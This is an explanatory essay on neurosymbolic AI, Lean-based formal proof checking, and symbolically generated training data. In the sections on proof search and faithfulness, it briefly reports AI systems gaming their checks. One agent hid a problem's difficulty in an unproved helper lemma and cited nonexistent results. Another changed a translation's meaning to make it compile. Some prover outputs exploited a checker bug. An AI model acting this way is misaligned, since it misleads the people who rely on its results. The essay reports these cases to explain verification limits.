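# Does general AI need both symbolic verification and world models?

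## The claim and the terms it uses

AI researchers have disagreed for decades about what a machine would need to be competent at most of what people do, rather than at a single task such as chess or translation. The current dispute centers on a claim the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made in July 2025. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) wrote that a neurosymbolic base, which joins neural networks to programs that follow exact symbolic rules, is "likely to be necessary but not sufficient" for artificial general intelligence. He added that AI systems still lack proper ways to build symbolic models of the world as a new situation unfolds.

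Events in mathematics have since made the question more pressing. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the result. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof amazing but denied that it meant general intelligence had arrived. Alpöge and Claude had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics, and such exact checking is hard to arrange in most other fields. A month earlier OpenAI had released a large batch of mathematical results. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, thought they could be either a real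 step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data with no reach beyond mathematics, but OpenAI had published too little to tell which.

### Where the claim comes from

The "necessary but not sufficient" wording is older than these systems. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) set out four prerequisites for "robust" artificial intelligence, meaning AI that applies its knowledge systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems and transfers what it learns from one context to another, as an ordinary adult does.

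Marcus puts a hybrid architecture first because it combines learning from large amounts of data with symbol manipulation. He then asks for a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, such as the fact that when a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's colour or the drink inside. Reasoning mechanisms have to draw conclusions from that store. For example, a child is alone at noon with a closed jar that holds a cookie, and at 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. An observer can infer that the child opened the jar, took the cookie, ate it and closed the jar, but not whether the child ate the cookie before closing the jar.

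The remaining ingredient is the cognitive model, a running record of which people and things are in a particular situation, what properties they have, and what happened when. For example, someone who hears that a shelf is empty, then that two books were added, then one more, will think of the shelf as holding three books. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, kept no such record. When Marcus gave it a prompt that said some clothes had been left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, then asked where they were, it continued "at my mom's house". GPT-2 is long obsolete, so this example illustrates the idea but is not evidence about current systems.

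The 2025 claim has its second half because a system can have a cognitive model without being able to build one. Cyc, a huge database of common-sense rules created by the computer scientist Doug Lenat, could draw subtle inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from statements of what was true at each point in the story, but engineers had translated the plot into formal logic by hand. Marcus thinks Cyc showed that symbolic reasoning over rich models is possible. The unsolved part is getting a system to derive the model from text or video by itself, which it would have to do for everyday use.

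Between 2020 and 2025, the claim shifted from robust AI, which Marcus had described as a more modest goal than artificial general intelligence and a step towards it, to general intelligence itself. The old argument carries over if every general system must also be robust, which is a plausible assumption but can be disputed. Someone might call a system general even if it were competent across most tasks but failed unpredictably on a few, and could then accept that robustness needs symbols while denying that generality does. Marcus has also become less confident. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, ruled out any path to general intelligence without neurosymbolic AI, but a year later he used the word "likely".

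### The main terms

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next word of a text, over and over, across an enormous body of writing. GPT-2 was nothing more than that. The systems that now go by the same name have usually had further training and can often call other software. OpenAI's o3, one of the two models in the title of Marcus's 2025 essay, can write a short program in the language Python and pass it to a Python interpreter, which runs it. (Whether this alone makes o3 neurosymbolic depends on a definition that researchers dispute.)

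The interpreter is a symbolic system, a program that works on explicit symbols by exact rules. Much of its power comes from variables. In the equation y = 3x + 2, the letter x stands for any number. If x is 3, y is 11, and the rule works just as well for a number nobody has tried before. Neural networks offer no such guarantee. In the 1990s Marcus trained a simple kind of network to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, such a network typically returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person would see at once that the task is to repeat the input. How far this result from small early networks applies to modern language models is part of the debate.

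Symbolic systems have a weakness too. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (Scientific American, 2025) explains that they cope badly with messy material such as human language, because capturing it takes vast databases of rules that are difficult to build and slow to search. Combining the two approaches is appealing because each has weaknesses.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions scores, called rewards, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. DeepMind's program DQN learned to play Atari video games this way. For a language model, the action is an answer, and the score can come from people's ratings or from a program that tests whether the answer is right, for example by running it as code or passing a proof to Lean. When a program tests the answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable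 rewards.

A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes, particularly after an action, but people use the term loosely. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the term has come to stand for everything existing AI lacks. Marcus uses "world model" and "cognitive model" almost interchangeably and wants both to be symbolic, which many builders of world models do not require.

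General AI is a system competent across most intellectual and practical tasks, including kinds that were absent from its training. It is more often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, AGI. Marcus (2026) disputes this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expecting many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The definition used here excludes a system that is superb at mathematics and poor at everything else. It doesn't require a system to work the way a human mind does or to contain any particular components.

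### What "required" can mean

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, since a car with a full tank and a flat battery will not start.

The two halves of "necessary but not sufficient" therefore need very different evidence. "Not sufficient" is a safe claim, because a single system that has symbolic components and is not general is enough to prove it, and such systems are common. Google Search, as Marcus pointed out in 2020, combined neural networks with a symbolic graph of facts, and nobody considered it a general intelligence.

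Whether an ingredient is "necessary" is much harder to settle. A general system with no symbolic components would disprove the claim that symbols are necessary, but there is not yet any system that all sides accept as general. The evidence has to come indirectly, from theorems about what any competent system must contain or from patterns in how systems without the ingredient fail. Marcus argued in 2020 that too much useful knowledge is abstract for a robust system to do without tools that manipulate abstractions, and that symbol manipulation is the only machinery known to do this reliably. The second premise describes the state of engineering at the time. It makes necessity a reasonable bet, but it would no longer hold if someone found another mechanism. Marcus left room for that by asking for symbols and deep learning "or something like them".

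There is a further ambiguity, and it causes more confusion than the first. Someone who says that general AI requires a world model, or symbolic reasoning, may mean any of these:

- Every general system will turn out to contain it, whether or not anyone put it there.
- In practice, nobody will reach general AI without training for it on purpose.
- Designers must build it in as a separate component.

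A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, a network trained only to predict the next word might become generally competent, and inspection might show that its internal activity tracks the state of whatever the text describes. That network would be consistent with the claim that every general system contains a world model, but it would refute both the claim that designers must build one in and the claim that they must train for one.

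Symbol manipulation, too, may take place inside a neural network. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this idea "implementational connectionism"; the rival "eliminative" kind does without symbols altogether. Human beings may be an example of the implementational kind. Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants could pick up a pattern such as "la ta ta" and recognise it in entirely new syllables, and Marcus takes this as evidence that human thought manipulates symbols. If so, symbol manipulation can run on neurons, without a separate symbolic program. Whether the infants were born with this ability or had learned it by seven months is a separate question, and it is close to what AI designers want to know.

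The ambiguity arises in a real dispute about DQN. The program reached superhuman scores at some games, including Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. No part of it explicitly represented the ball's speed or the paddle's position. Marcus counts DQN as lacking a cognitive model, but concedes in a footnote that "hair-splitters" could point to internal states that partly correspond to one. He answers that such systems transfer too poorly to new circumstances for those states to support any strong claim. That seems the right kind of answer, because it replaces the question of where the model is with one that an experiment can decide, namely what the system can do when the situation changes.

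GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that Astra scored 63%, and 99% when it ran through a new software adapter. ARC Prize also reported that Astra had written itself compact symbolic notes. In one environment, it recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and which control performed each operation. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models.

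This supports the claim that general systems will turn out to contain such models, though the evidence comes from one system on one test. It gives much weaker support to the claim that designers must build them in. OpenAI has not explained how Astra works, so nobody outside the company can say whether its engineers aimed for this behaviour or it emerged from training that had other goals. If it emerged, Astra would weaken a different part of Marcus's case, because in 2020 he compared waiting for cognitive models and reasoning to emerge from ever larger bodies of training text to waiting for a miracle. Marcus also notes that nobody knows how robust the new ability is, and calls this the key question.

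### Four positions

Researchers leaned toward Marcus's view in 2025. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, the vast majority said no, and most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be needed. The survey measures only opinion, and it predates the mathematical results of 2026. The participants in the debate divide roughly as follows.

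Marcus holds that general AI requires both symbolic components and world models. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez defends the symbolic part of this view, mainly as a way to fix the unreliability of current systems.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that general AI requires a learned world model but not symbolic components. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI and that he regards language models as a dead end. He has also called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

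Others expect ordinary training, with enough data and computing power, to produce both abilities without special design. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything," a claim Marcus quotes in order to attack. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agrees with this group about symbols. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that exploit raw computation have repeatedly beaten methods that encode human knowledge, and in 2025 he still thought that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was probably a mistake.

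The boldest position is that training on problems whose answers a program can check is enough to reach general AI. Few people say this outright. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, comes close in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", and that people can test whether an AI has made a better AI. The argument depends on that last step, because without it the prediction covers only testable tasks, which leaves out much of what a general system would have to do.

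Some of these positions conflict less than they seem to. If ordinary training produced a general system that manipulates symbols internally, Marcus would have been right about what such a system contains and Hinton about how to produce one. LeCun and Marcus agree that today's language models lack adequate world models, but disagree about whether world models have to be symbolic.

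## How formal checking works and what it guarantees

Formal checking uses exact rules to test whether an output satisfies a precisely written statement. Its strictest form is checking mathematical proofs with programs called proof assistants. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, as a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A computer can therefore process all three as code.

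### From a statement to an accepted proof

The user first writes the statement in Lean's language, in which every expression has one exact meaning. The theorem below slightly extends an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

```
theorem equal_to_same (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : c = b) : a = c := by
  rw [h1]
  exact h2.symm
```

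The first line states the theorem. It introduces a, b and c as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), assumes that a = b and c = b, labels these assumptions h1 and h2, and ends with the claim to prove, a = c. The indented lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a permitted move that changes what remains to be proved. The tactic `rw [h1]` uses the first assumption to rewrite a as b, so the goal becomes b = c. The second assumption is c = b, so `h2.symm` reverses it, and `exact` uses the result to prove the goal. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. If the last line were `exact h2`, Lean would report an error, because it treats c = b and b = c as different statements and needs a rule to get from one to the other.

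Other tactics are far more powerful, and some run long searches. Their code is large and may contain mistakes, so Lean does not rely on it to judge whether a proof is correct. Lean turns the tactics into a full proof in a minimal internal language, which a small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects. As *What is the kernel?* explains, users get the convenient features of a large system without having to trust the code that provides them. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the same design in another proof program, where neither a bad search nor a bug in a tactic can get an invalid proof accepted.

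The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a neural network wrote it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory and that he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes to compile the code. Nobody could read the whole proof, but a person who wants to know what Claude proved only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

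### The propose-and-check loop

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Many tactics are available at each step, most do not lead to a proof, and the kernel does not choose between them. Neural networks can make these guesses in a propose-and-check loop. The network suggests a step or a whole proof, the proof assistant tests it, and the network uses any error message in its next attempt. Because the proof assistant rejects wrong guesses, they only waste computing time, and a network that makes many of them can still produce correct proofs.

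Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a plain version of this loop, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file that contains the target theorem and `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean temporarily accepts in place of a proof. The loop succeeds when the file compiles with no `sorry` left. A more elaborate agent from the same team tried 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and solved nine. The plain loop then solved the same nine, though at higher cost on the harder ones. The team chose those nine because the elaborate agent had solved them, so we don't know how many of the 353 the plain loop would have solved.

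With smaller language models, the plain loop solved none of the nine problems, even though it used the same Lean checker. The checker makes the results reliable and gives feedback, but the model has to come up with the ideas. In its failed attempts, the elaborate agent often moved a problem's whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the target, and left that lemma as a `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also relied on "established" results that did not exist. A hurried human reader might have missed these gaps, but a file containing a `sorry` does not count as a proof.

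### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the loop to train a network as well as to filter its guesses. The company announced the system in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

Training required far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind adapted a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean and gave it around one million of them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and a system can practise by proving or disproving it.

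A separate network, the solver, then looked for proofs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its task much like a board game, in which the position consists of the facts proved so far and the current goal, the moves are tactics, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. DeepMind trained the solver with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had already mastered chess, shogi and Go. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that AlphaProof also took over AlphaZero's value network, which estimates how promising a position is so that the search can concentrate on the better ones. Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to grade them. The solver trained further on each verified proof and could then go on to harder problems.

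AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest, using a method called test-time reinforcement learning. It generated variants of the problem it was working on, trained on the ones it proved or disproved, and returned to the original problem with the updated network.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

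People had translated the six contest problems into formal language by hand. Marcus, who admired AlphaProof as a neurosymbolic system, called this "a kind of cheat on the input" and compared it to engineers translating *Romeo and Juliet* for Cyc. His objection was fair in 2024. Machine translation was good enough for training, where the system could still learn from a mistranslated problem, but in a contest a mistranslation means solving the wrong problem.

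The objection is now much weaker within mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rated 21% of its own single-attempt translations as faithful, compared with 83% for each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The newer models' true rates are probably higher, because a closer review of the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected found only 4 real errors. Opus 5.5 was itself one of the reviewers, so that finding calls for some caution. Success with textbook theorems does not address Marcus's wider complaint that AI cannot derive a formal model of an everyday situation from text or video.

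AlphaProof is now well behind newer systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, and that two other systems each solved all 12 problems of that year's Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof alone on the nine Erdős problems, it solved none. They attribute the plain loop's success to better general language models combined with feedback from Lean, and expect the advantage of more elaborate designs to shrink. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann hypothesis proof, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that people no longer need to write Lean code because AI can generate it.

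### What a pass guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to confirm this. A proof may use any definition or theorem in its own file or in the files it imports, and a command prints every axiom the result depends on, directly or indirectly. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. The list also shows hidden gaps, because Lean treats each `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, as an additional axiom.

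The guarantee assumes that the kernel works correctly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug, fixed that July, that could let a malicious program make the kernel accept a "proof" of any statement. Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs, since reinforcement learning rewards any proof the checker accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a since-fixed bug in Lean. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends checking them with several independently written kernels. If a proof passes these checks, there is little reason to doubt that it proves the formal statement, though that statement may still be the wrong one or rest on false assumptions about the world.

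### Whether the statement means what its author intended

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, but subtracting one from another must still return a natural number. When the true answer would be negative, Lean returns 0, which the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, calls a "garbage value". So 0 - 1 is 0, and 0 - 1 + 1 is 1. The seemingly obvious claim that n - 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n therefore fails at n = 0. An author can repair the claim by assuming that n is at least 1, or by using integers. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a Lean user advises avoiding subtraction of natural numbers where possible, and otherwise running an automatic search for counterexamples.

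Mistakes that leave a statement true but too easy to prove are more dangerous than mistakes that make it false, because no proof of a false statement will compile and somebody will eventually ask why. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function reaches its maximum on a set such as the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included. A faithful version states that some point x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the author swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", the statement says only that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivial because x can be y itself, so Lean will accept a correct one-line proof.

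Errors of both kinds are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five widely used test sets and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible defects, and in 398 cases they produced a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that contradict one another. (Many problems occur in several variants, so these figures are not error rates.)

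A formal proof can also accompany a paper without covering its main result. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 papers. By Buzzard's count on Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

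More feedback from the checker does not solve the problem and can hide it. Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-5.2 agent access to Lean's error messages while it translated. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% were judged faithful. The error messages accounted for most of the rise in compiling translations, but nearly half of that rise consisted of translations that were judged unfaithful. The agent had sometimes fixed errors by changing what the code meant.

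No formal check can fully establish that a formal statement matches its intended meaning, because that meaning exists in ordinary language or in someone's head, and Lean can only compare formal statements. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, therefore has a separate judge check whether its translations are faithful. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a partial test on 492 machine-translated conjectures about number sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few known terms of the sequence. People still reviewed the results by hand and accepted 44.

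Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since an error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, but this evidence is much weaker than the kernel's check of the proof.

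### Whether the axioms describe the world

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, draws attention to the Lean proof that OpenAI released with the result. The result is about the equations and doesn't imply that water in a pipe could reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and water is made of molecules. Only measurement can establish how well the equations fit a real flow.

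Pure mathematicians can mostly ignore this gap because they want to know what follows from the axioms, but in engineering it can be fatal. Suppose a proof shows that a car's software will always brake in time if the tyres have a certain grip on the road. On ice, where the grip is lower, the car can crash even though the theorem is still true. A person or a world model has to supply the right value for the grip, and the kernel can't check it.

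### Weaker checks

Most automatic checks used in AI training and evaluation guarantee less than a proof does. The table compares four of them. Answer matching applies to questions with a single known answer. The examples for the other checks use a program that should sort a list of numbers into ascending order.

| Check | What a pass establishes | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary type checker | The program returns the right kind of object, here a list of numbers | The program always returns an empty list |
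| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the inputs tested | The program drops repeated numbers, and no test list contains a repeat |
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the stored one | The answer was a lucky guess, or two errors cancelled out |
| Proof checking | The program meets its specification on every possible input | The specification only asks for ascending order, so an empty list satisfies it |

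Proof checking removes the doubt about untested inputs, but the sorting program that returns an empty list can still pass it, just as it can pass a type check. To exclude that program, someone has to remember to specify that the output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Proof checking is also closely related to type checking, since Lean's kernel is a type checker whose types are rich enough to express theorems.

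Answer matching also requires someone to already know the answer, so, as the research group Epoch AI points out, it can't be used on open problems. Solving some open problems means finding a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, which a computer can then test easily, but most require a proof of a general statement.

Developers can also train a neural network to do the checking. MiniMax's *MaxProof* combines a language model with a learned verifier, and exceeded the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 Olympiad problems. A learned verifier can check proofs written in ordinary language, without translation into Lean. But it can make mistakes, and a model trained against it will be rewarded for any faulty argument the verifier misses.

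### What a domain needs

Formal checking requires a formal language for writing outputs, agreed rules for what counts as valid, and a written specification of success. Mathematics comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but some areas are formalized more fully than others. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

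Software has formal languages and exact rules, and Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends Lean for verifying programs, hardware and communication protocols as well as mathematics. But most software lacks a complete specification. In Lorica's (2026) interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discusses why specifications matter more as AI writes more of the code. If a program can produce both the code and the proof, people spend a larger share of their work deciding what the code should do.

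In most other work, the specification is even harder to write. A law firm could have a program check that a letter to a client is under 500 words and cites only cases that exist. It is much harder to specify what makes the advice sensible, because that depends on the client's aims, how a court is likely to read a word like "reasonable", and what the other side will do next.

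## Training data generated by symbolic rules

Symbolic systems can generate problems as well as check answers. In symbolic data augmentation, a program follows exact rules to produce examples with known answers, and a neural network trains on them. The same program can often do both jobs, but only checking guarantees that an answer is correct. A network trained on a million valid proofs can still produce an invalid one, which a proof checker such as Lean would reject.

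The main reason to generate training data is that networks learn from millions of examples, and few fields have that many human-written worked problems in a form a computer can process. AlphaProof's training began with problems that people had posed in ordinary language, but a rule-based generator doesn't need any human-written problems.

### A small generator

Suppose a programmer writes three rules about families:

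- If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.
- Two different people with the same parent are siblings.
- The children of siblings are cousins.

The program then generates a family in which Ana is the parent of Ben and Cara, Ben is the parent of Dev, and Cara is the parent of Eli. It applies the rules until nothing new follows, deriving that Ben and Cara are siblings, Ana is the grandparent of Dev and Eli, and Dev and Eli are cousins. It traces each conclusion back to the facts used to derive it. Only two of the four facts are needed to conclude that Ana is Dev's grandparent, so the program can drop Cara and Eli from that question or leave them in as a distraction.

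Symbolic rules can generate a question about family relationships, its answer and the steps between them. Changing the names and enlarging the families produces as many questions as needed, all with correct answers, and adding generations makes the questions harder.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry applied the same procedure to Euclidean geometry on an enormous scale. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2024) describes the method. Newer systems have overtaken AlphaGeometry, but it is still an unusually clear example because its network learned from no human proofs.

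A sampler first draws a random diagram by adding one object at a time, such as a triangle and then the midpoint of one side. Building the diagram this way prevents contradictory assumptions.

A deduction engine then deduces everything it can about the diagram. Part of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one". The rest turns facts about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them together. Each part passes its results to the other until neither produces anything new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

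Next, the program traces each conclusion back to the premises it depends on. It then removes the many parts of the random diagram that are irrelevant to that conclusion, which leaves a theorem with a proof.

So far the proofs contain only steps that the engine can already find. Hard geometry problems often need an auxiliary point that the problem doesn't mention. For example, if AB and AC are equal in a triangle ABC, then the angles at B and C are equal, but AlphaGeometry's engine can't prove this from the triangle alone. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates triangles ABD and ACD, which have three matching sides, so their angles match too.

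Trinh and colleagues generate training examples that show how to add such points. Suppose the sampler draws the triangle with D, the midpoint of BC, already included. The engine proves that the two angles are equal, and the traceback shows that the proof needs D. The theorem involves only A, B and C, which can be drawn without D, so the program moves D from the premises into the proof. The training example now gives only the triangle, and its solution begins with "let D be the midpoint of BC". The program also tries deleting each auxiliary point and running the engine again, so that it keeps only the points the proof needs.

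DeepMind generated 100 million unique theorems with proofs in 72 hours on 100,000 processors. The longest proof had 247 steps, and about 9 million proofs included at least one auxiliary point. DeepMind then trained a language model on the full set, and again on those 9 million. The model had 151 million parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), which is tiny by current standards.

To solve a new problem, the engine first deduces all it can. If that isn't enough, the language model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again. On 30 problems from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with hand-written advice on where to add points, and 25 with the language model, close to the average gold medallist's score. None of the 30 problems had appeared in the training data.

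The network chose useful points better than the experts' written advice did, solving 25 problems rather than 18, although its training data came entirely from random diagrams and an engine that cannot add points itself. A version trained only on the 9 million examples with auxiliary points solved 21, so training to predict the engine's ordinary deductions also helped.

The test set did not cover all of Olympiad geometry. Even excluding combinatorial geometry, AlphaGeometry's specialised language could express only 75% of Olympiad geometry problems, and geometric inequalities were among those it left out. The general-purpose language Lean was not an easy substitute because, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, even in 2024 its library had such gaps in geometry that many Olympiad questions were impractical to state. DeepMind therefore used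 AlphaGeometry 2 alongside AlphaProof.

Trinh and colleagues list four things another field would need to use the method: a formal version of its objects and definitions, a way to sample random premises, an engine that draws conclusions from them, and a traceback procedure. Other areas of mathematics can meet these requirements with enough work. It is much less clear what a deduction engine for history or management would look like.

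### Mutated theorems and adjustable puzzles

A generator can also start from theorems people have already proved. *Alchemy* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this with Mathlib. One of its examples begins with the theorem that if a + b > c + d and m > 0, then m(a + b) > m(c + d). Another theorem is that if a > c and b > d, then a + b > c + d. The conclusion of the second theorem is an assumption of the first, so the program can replace that assumption with a > c and b > d. The new theorem is that if a > c, b > d and m > 0, then m(a + b) > m(c + d). To prove it, the program derives the old assumption from the new ones and then reuses the old proof. Lean checks the result, and the program discards any theorem whose proof fails.

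Wu and colleagues used symbolic rules to mutate 110,657 theorems into 6,326,649. The benefit was much smaller than the growth in data. An 8-billion-parameter language model went from proving 38.5% to 43.2% of a set of Mathlib theorems chosen to be unlike its training examples. On miniF2F, a test of competition problems, it went from 83 to 89 out of 244, though chance may explain some of that gain. Adding more examples of the same kind soon stopped helping. Each mutated theorem is one step away from an existing one, so the larger set contains far less than 57 times as much mathematics.

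Variety is a central concern for people who build puzzle generators. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) introduced a generator that covers planning, logic, grammar, causal reasoning and systems of equations. A single number controls the difficulty by changing, for example, proof depth or plan length. External programs, including theorem provers and planners, verify the answers.

Older collections often contain fixed puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. Reasoning Core instead generates both the rules and the starting position of each planning problem, because a model trained on a single puzzle world often fails when the rules change slightly. In a fuller paper of the same name, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) released 10 million examples for early training, which took about three days to generate on an ordinary server.

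They also added the puzzles to the training text of models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The models became better at predicting the right answers on a separate set of reasoning tests, and slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The best mixture had one puzzle token (a word or part of a word) for every two tokens of text. The models that saw puzzles also had more training overall, so the experiment doesn't show that puzzles are better than the same amount of extra text. Lacombe and colleagues think the skills could carry over to work such as legal reasoning, but have not tested this.

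### Warming up on abstract data

Developers normally start with random weights and train a language model on a huge collection of text. Several groups have tried first training the model briefly on sequences with no subject matter that a simple procedure produces.

The procedure can be as simple as writing balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks on brackets before training them to find one item in a list of 30 pairs. Accuracy was 98%, compared with 10% without the bracket training. This may be because closing a bracket correctly requires finding the one that opened it, which is similar to looking up an item in a list.

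Larger models also benefited from a warm-up on simple operations, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. They then needed only 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach their usual accuracy at predicting it. The figure was 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics. The warm-up data was less than 1% of the size of the main training data.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) warmed up language models on grids of coloured cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. Each sequence has a different rule, so the model must work it out from the earlier steps. The rule is a tiny neural network with random weights, so this generator is not strictly symbolic, but it contains no facts about the world either. The warm-up reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 6% in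 models with up to 3 billion parameters. It worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much ordinary text. The effect on reasoning was modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

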